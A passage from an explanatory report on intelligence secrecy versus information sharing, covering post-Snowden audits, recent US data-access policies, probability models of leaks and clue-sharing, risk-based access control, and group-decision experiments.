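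The NSA asked the auditors to soften that passage by describing its approach as tactical and reactive, and the auditors agreed that it had been both. The NSA also called its progress "a good news story" and pointed out that no controls can remove every risk. These are fair points. An agency that has just lost an unknown number of files cannot spend a year planning before it secures anything. But that urgency explains the agency's conduct in 2013 much better than its conduct in 2015, when it told Congress that it had finished work it could not document.

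The NSA gave the auditors another reason: the move from need-to-know to need-to-share, along with a new computing system for all the intelligence agencies, had completely changed how its technology had to work. The NSA was also doing most of the technical work for that common system. It did not say that this was why the number of privileged users rose, but the connection is plausible. Joining networks takes administrators who can work on all of them, so a policy meant to help analysts can also increase the number of administrators with broad access like Snowden's.

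The auditors chose seven high-risk initiatives, so their results cannot be projected onto the other 33, which may have gone better. The NSA generally agreed with their recommendations, but its plans fell short of them by still leaving some system administrators without the second identity check and not extending automated monitoring to everyone with privileged access. FCW's *Watchdog*, which covered the audit after its release, quoted the agency's reply that it ran one of the most complicated computing environments in the world.

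### Audits after 2016

Later reviews found the same faults. In November 2017, C4ISRNET (2017) reported that the Defense Department's inspector general had credited the department with progress against insider threats but concluded that "more progress is needed". According to Defense One (2019), the NSA's own inspector general found that data centres and equipment rooms still lacked proper two-person controls, and that staff did not properly scan removable media for viruses. The inspector general also found that the agency's security plans for its systems were often inaccurate or incomplete.

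Six years had passed since Snowden's leak. Two-person control is an old and well-understood precaution that needs no new technology, and the NSA had more reason than any other agency to adopt it. The rule was probably hard to follow day to day because it doubles the labour of every visit to a machine room, and nearly all the technicians who do the extra work are honest.

The Defense Department tightened its rules again after Teixeira's arrest in 2023. Thirteen years of reform had not covered the Air National Guard base on Cape Cod where he worked. The department promised, among other things, to bring its secure rooms up to the standards of other intelligence agencies. According to Federal News Network's *Is the Defense Department getting serious about insider threats?*, most of these measures were long overdue.

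### A restriction removed by mistake

A small programming error in 2023 produced something close to an experiment in need-to-share. The Department of Homeland Security runs a network for exchanging sensitive but unclassified information with state and local police, companies and foreign partners. One section, HSIN-Intel, holds intelligence reports and is open only to vetted intelligence staff from government agencies. On March 15, a contract developer who did not know the system tried to fix a warning message about permissions and accidentally changed the section's readership from a limited group to "everyone".

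The section stayed open until May 11. Kenneth Wainstein, the department's intelligence chief, responded to the results of an internal inquiry in *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (2024). People without approval had opened 439 reports a total of 1,525 times. Private-sector users accounted for 518 of those views, and users who were not American citizens accounted for 46. A team measuring customer usage noticed the error almost two months after it began.

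*Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025) reported that national security information had been open to "thousands" of users. WIRED magazine had first reported the exposure, using a memo that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The description is accurate about who could have read the reports, but the inquiry's figures suggest a milder harm. Government officials accounted for 63 per cent of the improper views, and most of them could have applied for access and been considered for it. Many of the others could have read such material on another part of the network. Visitors could not download or save anything, and almost all the reports that foreign users opened were about cybersecurity.

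Some of the material was still sensitive. Twenty-nine reports contained information about American people or organisations. One reproduced a social media post with a police officer's home address and telephone numbers, along with the names and addresses of the officer's family. The department's privacy office had rated the incident's impact as minimal to low, apparently without looking at any of the reports. Twelve reports that named Americans lacked the proper privacy markings, so a reviewer who trusted the labels would have missed them.

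The department knew exactly how often people without approval had opened its intelligence, but it does not seem to have asked whether any of them had found it useful. Nearly a thousand views came from federal, state and local officials who had not been approved but were potentially entitled to the reports, and some of those officials may have learned something that helped them in their jobs. If so, the approval process had been too strict for them. As a remedy, Wainstein ordered a message to staff explaining the different categories of personal information.

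In 2026 outsiders broke into the same network. Senator Mark Warner said in a statement (2026) that police and companies were using the network to help protect the football World Cup. Bordoloi (2026) reported that the intrusion probably took place in late May and early June, and that in July the department had still not said who was responsible or whether they had taken anything.

### Opening data again

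On March 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers between their databases. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) gives officials chosen by the president or an agency's head "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records so that they can find waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw guidance that hindered this access. They also had to give the federal government "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

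The order told agencies to review whether they were classifying more than they needed to, but it opened no classified files. It mostly covers information about citizens, such as tax, benefit and employment records. The argument about exposure applies to these records too, because combining them creates a much fuller picture of a person than any one agency had. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, objected that the order went against good data security practice and would serve deportation at the expense of privacy. Supporters can reply that fraud, like terrorism, often shows up only when someone compares two agencies' records.

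Meanwhile, the Army was building a network with more literally open access. Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is meant to give commanders and soldiers a common view of the battlefield from one shared pool of data. The defence company Anduril was building a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract, and had a version running eight weeks after winning it.

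On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, warned colleagues about its security. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", Chiulli wrote in a memo, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and the system kept no log of what they did. Outside companies had added applications that the Army had not checked. Three of these each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessing. Chiulli also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to ExecutiveGov.

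These were also SIPRNet's main weaknesses in 2010, fifteen years before this system was designed. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of a normal process for finding and fixing flaws. Prototypes often lack security features, and it is better to discover this in training than in a war. But access control is hard to add once users are accustomed to seeing everything, as the State Department and the NSA both found.

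In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made data sharing a general policy. His memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, ordered every part of the department to deliver a catalogue of its data within 30 days. The catalogues had to cover all classification levels and explain how to get access. The department's chief digital and AI office may order the release of any of this data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. Any office that refuses a request from the chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days.

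The phrase "valid purpose" preserves some of need-to-know, but the burden of making the case has shifted to the holder of the data. Under Directive 501, the analyst had to dispute a steward's refusal, whereas Hegseth's order gives the holder seven days to justify refusing a request from the digital and AI office. The deadline will speed up reasonable requests, but it may also lead a busy official to release a file because explaining the danger would take more than a week or require revealing a secret.

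The new access is meant to supply AI systems with data. Hegseth wanted leading commercial models available to three million military and civilian staff at all classification levels. He also wanted AI agents to help with tasks from office work to planning attacks. GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* explains that a companion memorandum reorganised the department's main data platform to suit such agents. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the access rules as "aggressive".

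Hegseth accepted the danger, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The published text sets deadlines for opening data but none for monitoring the people and agents who would use it. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in a statute. It presumably cannot override a presidential order, but many of the detailed controls the department adopted after 2010 are only its own policy. Hegseth called the group doing this work a "barrier removal SWAT team", according to Air University, an Air Force institution.

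Hegseth also counted security authorisations and testing among the possible obstacles. As an authorising official, Chiulli found that every NGC2 user could see everything. If the department shortens such reviews, it will get new systems sooner, but it will also delay the discovery of faults like this one.

The Army has since expanded NGC2. In June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of the system's common data layer, with Palantir still a partner (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that this was part of a ten-year contract worth up to 20 billion dollars, and that officials expected the data and applications to be easier to spread to more headquarters than the radios. The part of the system that raised the question of who can see what is therefore likely to reach many units before the radios do.

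### What auditors count

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit of the network published in August, set out to examine whether the Army was meeting users' needs and whether it could extend the system across the service. It recommended a detailed schedule and an estimate of the total cost. Both are sensible for a programme that had a budget of about 3.3 billion dollars through 2026, but neither would show Congress whether a private can now open a general's files.

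Auditors work from the questions they receive and the standards an agency has agreed to meet. Most of those standards require that a control exist, such as a training course, an identity card or a second lock. An auditor can check this in a few months, and the answer is hard to dispute. At the NSA, the Department of Defense Inspector General also tried to get into server racks and tested whether the new identity checks kept administrators out of systems they had no permission to use. These tests are more informative because they show whether the control works. An auditor could extend them by copying ten thousand harmless files from an ordinary account and timing how long it takes for anyone to respond.

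Even a good test of a control does not show how many leaks it has prevented, and large leaks are too rare for the record to show this either. If they happen at random about once every four years, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the next four years even if the new controls are useless. An agency can easily credit its reforms for a quiet period that was due to luck.

The work lost to restrictions would be easier to measure, but agencies have published almost nothing about it. When the State Department closed its database to SIPRNet, it could have counted how many people had been searching it, how many later asked for cables, how many it refused and how long the rest waited. It could also have asked a sample of those users what they did instead. These data would have given Swart's testimony numerical support.

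Hegseth's order may produce some of these figures by accident. If offices have to justify each refusal within seven days, the department will have a record of who refused what and why, but no matching record of the files that someone released in a hurry and should have withheld.

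## Formal models of secrecy and sharing

Formal models show how exposure and fragmentation depend on how many people have access and how much each of them sees, but they cannot supply the figures that agencies have not published.

In a simple model, an agency has 1,000 analysts. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year and can open a random 5 per cent of the agency's files. An analyst who leaks gives away every file they can open. The numbers are invented and some of the assumptions are unrealistic, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

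### The chance that somebody leaks

Let n be the number of people with access and p the chance that any one of them leaks during the year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one leaks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

One person keeps quiet with probability 1 − p, so all n keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person leaks is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the 1,000 analysts, this is about 9.5 per cent a year, or roughly one leak a decade.

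A post on the blog The Noisy Channel applied the formula to companies. A company of 20,000 people is 99 per cent certain to have a leak even if each employee's chance of leaking is slightly less than 1 in 4,000. With equally reliable staff, the chance of a leak is less than 20 per cent in a company of 900 and about 2 per cent in one of 90. The post added that each employee's chance of leaking probably rises with the size of the company, because people in a large organisation have less stake in its success and hiring standards slip as it grows.

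The share of files each analyst can open does not affect the chance of some leak, but it greatly affects how many files the agency should expect to lose. If each analyst can open 5 per cent of the files, about 50 analysts can open any given file, so it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in a year. If all 1,000 can open it, the chance is 9.5 per cent. These percentages are also the shares of its files that the agency should expect to lose each year.

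Restrictions on access could make staff less loyal. The Noisy Channel warned that they signal distrust, and that people who learn a secret through rumour may feel less bound to keep it. But the 5 per cent limit would have to make each analyst 20 times as likely to leak for the agency to lose as much as it would under full access.

It is a bigger assumption that analysts leak independently of one another, since an unpopular war could turn several against the agency at once. Suppose all the risk falls in one year out of ten, when each analyst's chance of leaking is 1 in 1,000. The average chance of a leak drops to about 6.3 per cent a year, but about a quarter of the bad years will have two or more leakers.

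*Models for Managing Secrets* (Steele, 1989) describes a model in which the likelihood of disclosure grows as the square of the number of people who know. Doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk under the first formula, as long as the risk is small, but quadruples it under a square law. The difference comes from treating conversations, rather than people, as the source of leaks. The article refers to a "clique communication model". In a clique, everybody is connected to everybody else, so n people have n(n − 1)/2 connections, a number that grows roughly as the square of n.

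*Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix by a classification specialist and former research scientist, uses both laws. It treats spying as proportional to the number of people who know the secret. Its rough guess is that one cleared person in 100,000 is a spy, give or take a factor of ten. It applies the square law to careless talk, as when two colleagues discuss their project in a canteen or a car pool, one lets something slip, and a stranger overhears. A thousand people who all mix form 499,500 pairs, while ten isolated groups of 100 form only 49,500. Separating the groups therefore cuts the opportunities for careless talk by a factor of about ten, although just as many people know the secret.

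The square law weakens in large projects because nobody has time to talk to 10,000 colleagues. If each person talks to about 100 others regardless of the project's size, the number of pairs grows only in proportion to the number of people. The law fits secrets that people discuss, such as a new weapon's range. The first formula better describes the leaks by Manning and Snowden, because each copied files alone.

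People adjust to these risks without being told to. *Circles of Trust* (Lee and Persson 2010) presents a model in which larger social networks may share less information, and people form small groups with few outside ties to commit themselves to secrecy. Miller's diplomats did something similar when they left sensitive passages out of their cables.

### The chance that somebody holds every clue

Now suppose that a plot becomes visible only to someone who can open all of k particular files. Let s be the share of files that each analyst can open. One analyst can open all k with probability s^k, so the chance that at least one of the n analysts can do so is

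1 − (1 − s^k)^n

When s is 5 per cent, an analyst has 1 chance in 400 of holding both of two clues. Across 1,000 analysts, the chance that somebody holds both is about 92 per cent. It drops to about 12 per cent for three clues and 0.03 per cent for five. The same calculation for wider access gives these results:

| Share each analyst can open | Expected share of files leaked in a year | Somebody holds two clues | Somebody holds three clues | Somebody holds five clues |
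|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 92% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 2% | Almost certain | Almost certain | 27% |
| 30% | 3% | Almost certain | Almost certain | 91% |
| 100% | 9.5% | Certain | Certain | Certain |

The expected loss grows in proportion to s, the share of files each analyst can see, while the chance that at least one analyst holds every clue grows much faster until it approaches certainty. Raising s from 5 to 30 per cent multiplies the expected loss by six and the chance that somebody holds all five clues by about 3,000. Opening the remaining 70 per cent of files to every analyst then triples the loss but raises that chance very little. If these assumptions held, an agency would usually do best with access between strict need-to-know and full need-to-share.

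### Clues in different agencies

The assumption that most exaggerates the case for narrow access is that each analyst sees a random selection of files. Real analysts see the files of their own agency. If the 1,000 analysts and all the files are divided equally among ten agencies, and each analyst can open only half of their own agency's files, each still sees 5 per cent of the total and the expected loss is still 0.5 per cent a year. But two randomly placed clues will be in the same agency only one time in ten, and otherwise nobody can see both. The chance that any analyst sees both therefore falls from 92 per cent to about 10 per cent.

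Giving analysts the rest of their own agency's files would double the expected loss and leave that 10 per cent almost unchanged. The result depends on whether anybody can see across the boundary between agencies. If the agencies let ten of the 1,000 analysts open everything, somebody can always open all the clues, and the expected loss rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent.

But there is now a 0.1 per cent chance each year that one of the ten gives away everything, which the average does not show. An adversary who knows who they are will concentrate on recruiting or deceiving them. If that makes each of them ten times more likely to leak, the chance of a total loss rises to about 1 per cent a year.

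Analysts may also fail to notice clues they hold. If they recognise each one at the 75 per cent rate that the Webster Commission cited, the original chance of combining two clues falls from 92 to 76 per cent, and the chance of combining three falls from 12 to 5 per cent. Analysts must also have read the files that contain the clues. Suppose that each analyst has time to read only 5 per cent of all the files, chosen more or less at random. Giving each analyst access to the other 95 per cent doesn't increase the chance that somebody reads both clues, but it raises the expected loss from 0.5 to 9.5 per cent. If ten analysts have full access and read at the same speed, the chance that one of them reads both clues is only 2.5 per cent.

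Wider access therefore helps a busy analyst mainly when she can search for the few files that bear on her question. In the airliner plot, analysts had wide access but poor search tools. A group can also combine clues that no member holds alone if its members tell one another what they know. Experimenters have tested this directly.

### Cells and hubs

The idea of a few people who see everything resembles one of the structures in *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006). The paper models an organisation whose members can tell one another compromising facts about themselves, such as where they live. A member who knows these facts about a colleague can punish him for failing to cooperate, so confiding helps the organisation function. But when the police catch a member, they also catch everyone who confided in him.

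Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate the choice with an organisation of four members. The organisation gains 1 for each member who confides in somebody and loses 2 for each member the police catch. The police have a one in four chance of catching each of A and B, who have already confided in each other. They are more likely to catch C and D, who must decide whom to confide in.

Suppose the police have a 30 per cent chance of catching C and the same chance of catching D. If C confides in D, the expected loss rises by 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, which is the loss from an arrest multiplied by the chance that the police catch D and would otherwise have missed C. If C confides in A instead, the police can reach C by catching either A or B, which has a probability of 7/16, so the expected loss rises by 2 × 7/16 × 0.7, or about 0.61. C and D should therefore confide in each other and form a separate pair.

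If C and D each have a 60 per cent chance of being caught, the expected loss is 0.48 from confiding in D and 0.35 from confiding in A. C and D should then both confide in either A or B, who becomes a hub. The hub is better whenever C and D's chance of being caught is above 7/16.

In the general case, when members face similar risks, the best structure is either no sharing or a set of two-person cells. If their risks differ enough, the best structure is a hierarchy around one or two of the safest members, who hold the secrets of those most at risk. Members with intermediate risks may stay in separate pairs.

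If investigating everyone equally leads the organisation to form pairs, the police do better to leave one member alone and divide their effort among the rest. The organisation responds by making the safe member its hub, which is less efficient for it than pairs. In another version of the model, members attract attention by taking part in crimes, and the best hub can be a boss who takes no part. Baccara and Bar-Isaac thought this matched what investigators knew of the Mafia.

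In an earlier model from *Power and Information Leakage in Organizations* (Baccara, 2004), egalitarian organisations are more likely when the outside threat is weak, and a stronger threat produces hierarchies under some conditions.

The model suggests that an intelligence agency should give the widest access to the people an adversary is least able to turn or deceive. American agencies did not follow this rule when they gave wide access to administrators such as Snowden.

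The model leaves out the main reason to share intelligence, which is to put facts together. Members of the criminal organisation benefit from information because it gives them power over one another. A two-person cell can enforce loyalty but is unlikely to hold five clues. The case for a hub is therefore stronger in an intelligence agency than in the model, provided the people in the hub can keep up with the reading.

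### Delay at HP Labs

Companies face a similar choice with trade secrets. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) examined this choice at HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm. It begins with a simple model in which sharing improves decisions and innovation but makes leaks more likely. A firm should restrict information less when a leak would do little damage and colleagues need the information for their work. Trustworthy staff and legal protections, such as patents and confidentiality agreements, also make openness safer.

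The researchers then interviewed five people at one site, from the lab director to a front-line engineer, for about an hour and a half each. The lab had deliberately kept most information open to its own staff. Many people could see quite sensitive material, but the director thought the exchange of ideas outweighed the risk. Staff guarded clients' information much more closely than technical secrets. They kept government material on machines with no network connection and destroyed it as soon as they could.

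The lab relied mainly on trust and on records of who had seen what. In one software project, managers put identifying tags in each copy of the source code so they could trace a leaked copy to its recipient. Several interviewees thought this worked, but tagging delayed distribution of the code and lengthened the project.

Staff complained about delay more often than about worse decisions or less creativity, which were the complaints the researchers had expected. Delay is a serious problem for a company because getting a product to market first is one of the main ways to profit from research. Delays also add up when each file reveals the need for another. If every request takes three days, an analyst who needs four restricted files, one after another, waits 12 days.

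The study does not show that delay is the main harm of secrecy. People notice delay because they know what they are waiting for, but someone who never learns that a useful file exists doesn't know to complain. The sample was also tiny, as the study acknowledges, and all five participants worked at a lab where most information was open.

One engineer said that if he saw a colleague at HP about to make a serious mistake, he would tell the colleague something he was not supposed to reveal and ask him not to pass it on. Small exceptions like this can make strict rules tolerable, and auditors are unlikely to count them. But they depend on the kind of trust between colleagues that Snowden exploited.

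### Why most alarms are false

Supporters of wide access usually propose monitoring to deal with the risk of leaks. Suppose ten people are leaking on a network with 500,000 users, about as many as SIPRNet had. Software that flags 90 per cent of leakers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag nine leakers and about 500 innocent people, so fewer than 2 per cent of the people it flags would be leakers.

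The software clears 99.9 per cent of honest users, but most of its alerts are false because honest users outnumber leakers by about 50,000 to one. If it checks everyone afresh each day, it will generate about 500 false alerts daily.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If investigators then use a test that also catches 90 per cent of leakers but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest people, they will be left with about eight leakers and five innocent users. But independence is hard to achieve. An honest administrator who moves large files at night may fail both tests for the same reason, and a leaker whose job involves moving large files may pass both.

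With the same error rates and one check a year, the agency of 1,000 analysts will get about one false alert a year and one true alert every 11 years. By the time a true one arrives, the security staff may have dealt with ten false alarms in a row and be inclined to accept any reasonable explanation.

Monitoring can still be worthwhile. Suppose it stops nine leakers out of ten after they have copied 1 per cent of what they can open. Under full access, the agency's expected loss falls from 9.5 to about 1 per cent of its files a year. That is twice the loss under the 5 per cent limit without monitoring, but every analyst can now open every clue. The WMD Commission proposed this combination of full access and monitoring, which looks attractive on these figures. However, the result depends almost entirely on stopping 90 per cent of leakers, a rate that no agency is known to have achieved.

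### Pricing each request

An agency could estimate the risk of each request and allow requests until the total risk reaches a limit, instead of choosing one level of access for everybody. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, proposed this to the Defense Department in a December 2004 report on "horizontal integration", meaning wider sharing across organisations. Secrecy News' *Jason Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) summarised the argument.

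JASON began by asking how many Secret and Top Secret documents the country could tolerate losing in a year. The answer has to be more than zero, because every operation carries some risk. JASON argued that the government should then increase sharing "all the way up to the acceptable risk level". Existing rules aimed to minimise risk, which JASON called the wrong measure. If the 1,000-analyst agency decided that it could accept losing 2 per cent of its files a year, it would raise each analyst's share from 5 to 20 per cent. The chance that at least one analyst held all of any three clues would then rise from 12 per cent to near certainty.

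JASON wanted officials to assess the risk of each use of a document as well as the damage its disclosure would cause. According to The Washington Times (2004), the report distinguished "soft access", in which a cleared person views a document once on a secure screen, from "hard access", in which the person gets a paper copy. The existing system made little use of such differences. JASON found that clearances took so long that many soldiers could not in practice get one, and that troops got around the rules by underclassifying documents. J. William Leonard, who oversaw classification across the government, broadly agreed, but thought battlefield units differed greatly from the Washington bureaucracy.

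The report also suggested tokens that people could trade. One token might represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues at IBM and the Defense Department pointed out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007) that JASON gave no method for calculating what a token was worth, and they tried to supply one.

Traditional access software gives only two answers. It opens a document if the user's clearance is high enough and the user belongs to every category the document carries, and otherwise refuses. Cheng and colleagues replaced this with a score:

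risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure

The agency sets two limits on the score. The system grants requests below the "soft boundary" and refuses those above the "hard boundary". It grants requests in between, but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, and deducts the risk from the user's risk budget. Managers periodically compare what each user achieved with the risk they took, and give more risk credit to those who used theirs well. In a more ambitious version, users could trade risk credit, so that someone with a promising lead could buy it from colleagues who didn't need theirs.

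The paper's example is an investment firm whose fund manager occasionally needs detailed secrets about one company. A traditional system must either give the manager permanent access to every company's secrets or deny access to all of them. The manager could instead use a risk budget to see a few secrets at a time, and the firm could relax its limits for everyone during a market crisis.

To estimate the probability, Cheng and colleagues separated betrayal from carelessness. The chance of betrayal depends on a "temptation index":

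temptation = a^(d − u) / (m − d)

Here d is the document's sensitivity level and u is the user's clearance level. The number a sets how quickly temptation rises when a document is too sensitive for the user, and m is a level so high that no computer should make the decision. If Secret is level 2, Top Secret is level 3, a is 10 and m is 5, the index for a user with a Secret clearance is 0.33 for a Secret document and 5 for a Top Secret one.

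The second part of the estimate covers slips of the tongue. The system compares the chance of such a slip with the chance the organisation will accept, which is higher for users with a strong need to know about the subject. Need-to-know thus becomes a matter of degree, and a weak need raises the estimated risk of granting access to a document without ruling it out.

Under the charging scheme, users pay only for risk above the soft boundary, so someone who opens 250,000 documents that each fall just below it pays nothing. That gap would matter in a leak like Manning's. The basic formula also prices each document separately, so it ignores aggregation. An agency would need to charge for the running total as well.

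### Why the price is hard to set

The model still has to turn temptation into a probability. Cheng and colleagues used an S-shaped curve:

probability of betrayal = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − c)))

T is the temptation index, c is the value of T at which the probability is one half, k sets how steep the curve is, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If c is 5 and k is 2, a user with a Secret clearance has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of leaking a Secret document. If k is 1, the chance is about 1 in 107. For a leak that would cost 10 million dollars, the price of opening the document is about 900 dollars in the first case and 93,000 dollars in the second. Both settings give an even chance of a leak for a Top Secret document, and neither is obviously wrong without a comparison with real leaks.

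Cheng and colleagues admitted that the probabilities are guesses, but argued that every access decision is a guess about someone's future conduct, and that it is better to state the guess openly and adjust it with experience. This is a good answer to the objection that the old rules are more objective. But leaks are so rare that the agency can correct its guesses only very slowly. If the 1,000 analysts go ten years without a leak, the agency can just about rule out a yearly rate of 3 leaks per 10,000 analysts, since at that rate there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, but it cannot distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

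The value of a document is also hard to estimate. Cheng and colleagues based it on the classification level, assuming that a leak at each level does a multiple of the damage of one at the level below. But the level is an official's judgement, and it can soon be out of date. A convoy's route, for example, is very sensitive until the convoy arrives and worth little afterwards. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) extends the IBM approach to labels that are uncertain or change over time. This makes the model more realistic but requires even more estimates.

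*Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that a malicious user may do damage before any precaution takes effect, and that the software may take a long time to estimate the risk.

Officials also have personal reasons to avoid stating how much loss is acceptable. An official who declares that the country can tolerate losing 50 Secret documents a year will have to defend that figure as soon as one appears in a newspaper. Secrecy News noted that JASON had not considered how classification serves agencies' political and bureaucratic interests, or what obstacles a risk-based system would face.

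Official advice has favoured managing risk over trying to eliminate it since at least the 1990s, when the Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* reported growing support for the change. In 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was still telling agencies not to base their classification guides on "eliminating risk entirely", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2017). The office told officials to reduce both the likelihood and the severity of harm, but they can do this without stating how much loss they would accept.

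## Experiments on groups whose information is divided

In the formulas for joining clues, an agency detects a plot only if one analyst can open every file that matters. A group can also detect a plot if its members tell one another what they know. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by dividing facts among the members of a group and asking them for a joint decision. Other researchers have varied who can communicate with whom, which is the closest anyone has come to a controlled trial of need-to-share.

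### Hidden profiles

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the standard design, which psychologists now call a hidden profile. The best option looks inferior to every member at first, and the group can see its merits only when members pool the facts that each alone knows.

In a small example, three people must choose between A and B. There are 11 equally convincing facts, seven for A and four for B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't.

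| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | Seven facts | Four facts |

Each member sees three facts for A and four for B, so all three prefer B and could agree on it within a minute. If they told each other everything they knew, they would choose A.

Discussion favours facts that the whole group already knows, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Suppose, for illustration, that each member mentions any fact she knows with a probability of 30 per cent. A fact that all three know then comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, and a fact that only one knows with a probability of 30 per cent. On average the group will hear about 2.6 facts for option B and 2.5 for option A, although A has nearly twice as many in its favour. A member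 who adds what she hears to what she already knew will end up with about 4.2 facts for A and 4 for B, nearly a tie. Stasser and Titus expected real discussions to go worse than this, because people also tend to recall and argue for facts that support the option they already prefer.

They tested the idea on 228 psychology students, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. Each rival had four good points, four bad ones and eight neutral ones. In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83 per cent of those groups chose the best candidate. In the other groups, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, although the group together had all eight. Of the 38 of these groups that reached a decision, only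 18 per cent chose him.

These students had a common goal and no instructions to withhold information, and Stasser and Titus had warned them that other members might have information they lacked. Even so, discussion slightly reduced support for the best candidate, from 25 to 20 per cent of members in one version of the experiment and from 21 to 17 per cent in another. The seven groups that chose him all included at least two members who had favoured him from the start. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand, but not significantly more of his bad points, which they could have learned from one another.

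Being allowed to share information did not make these groups share it. A need-to-share directive can remove an official's reason for withholding a fact, but she still has to think to mention it, and she has little reason to when everyone in the meeting already agrees. The Fort Hood investigators in San Diego and Washington were free to compare what they knew, but did so only briefly.

The same experiment also supports wide access, because groups in which everyone had read all the information did far better than groups whose members had to learn some of it from each other in discussion. But there were only 48 items to read, on three candidates, and even that may have been too much. Members of the fully informed groups remembered fewer of the winner's bad points after the discussion than before it, which Stasser and Titus thought might be a way of coping with overload. An analyst who gets thousands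 of new messages a day can't read them all and has to depend on colleagues to tell her what is in the rest.

### Later results

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden profile studies. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when every member had them all, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later experiment that summarises their findings. Larger groups generally talked longer but spent a greater share of the discussion on facts everyone knew. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on how children's heart specialists make decisions, adds that groups communicating by computer did about as well as groups meeting in person. Agencies should therefore not expect a messaging system alone to solve the problem.

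Groups may choose badly because students don't much care who becomes an imaginary president. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) tested this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving all members the same preferences and paying them for good choices. Apathy may explain some failures, but even these groups chose the inferior option most of the time.

Repetition seems to be part of the cause. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to discount an argument they have heard several times. When three members each mention the same weakness, a listener may count it as three weaknesses. Readers of the CIA's tainted reports could make the same mistake when several of them came from one controlled source.

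Groups make better decisions when they discuss the facts that only some members know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Everyone received the same half of the information, and the rest was divided among the members. The groups spent more time discussing what they all knew, but only the amount of divided information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. To improve such a meeting, a manager could ask each person in turn for something the others have not seen.

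People who know each other may find it easier to pool divided information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect when all members had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when members had different clues. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. Analysts at different agencies are often strangers, and they are also the most likely to hold different clues.

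Groups also seem to do better when they believe their problem has a definite answer. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment in which groups worked on a murder mystery. Some thought they had enough evidence to identify the killer, and others thought they did not. Those that thought they had enough were better at finding the scattered clues. Intelligence analysts rarely have that assurance, because there is no plot behind most sets of suspicious reports.

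### A game about a terrorist plot

The students could talk to anyone in their group. *Introduction to ELICIT* (Alberts, 2019) describes a computer game that the Defense Department's command and control research programme built to test different lines of communication. Seventeen players act as intelligence analysts and try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The game contains 68 facts. Each player receives two at the start, a third after five minutes and a fourth after ten, and nobody can solve the plot alone.

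Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School compared two group structures, a hierarchy and an open structure. The hierarchy has one overall leader and four teams, each with a team leader and three analysts. One team works on the question of who, another on what, and so on. *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency* (Powley and Nissen, 2009) used a version in which each team could post facts only to its own shared screen and read only that screen, while the overall leader could see all four. The open structure has no leaders or teams, and everyone can see everything. The hierarchy resembles a set of compartments with one person who can see into all of them, and the open structure resembles need-to-share.

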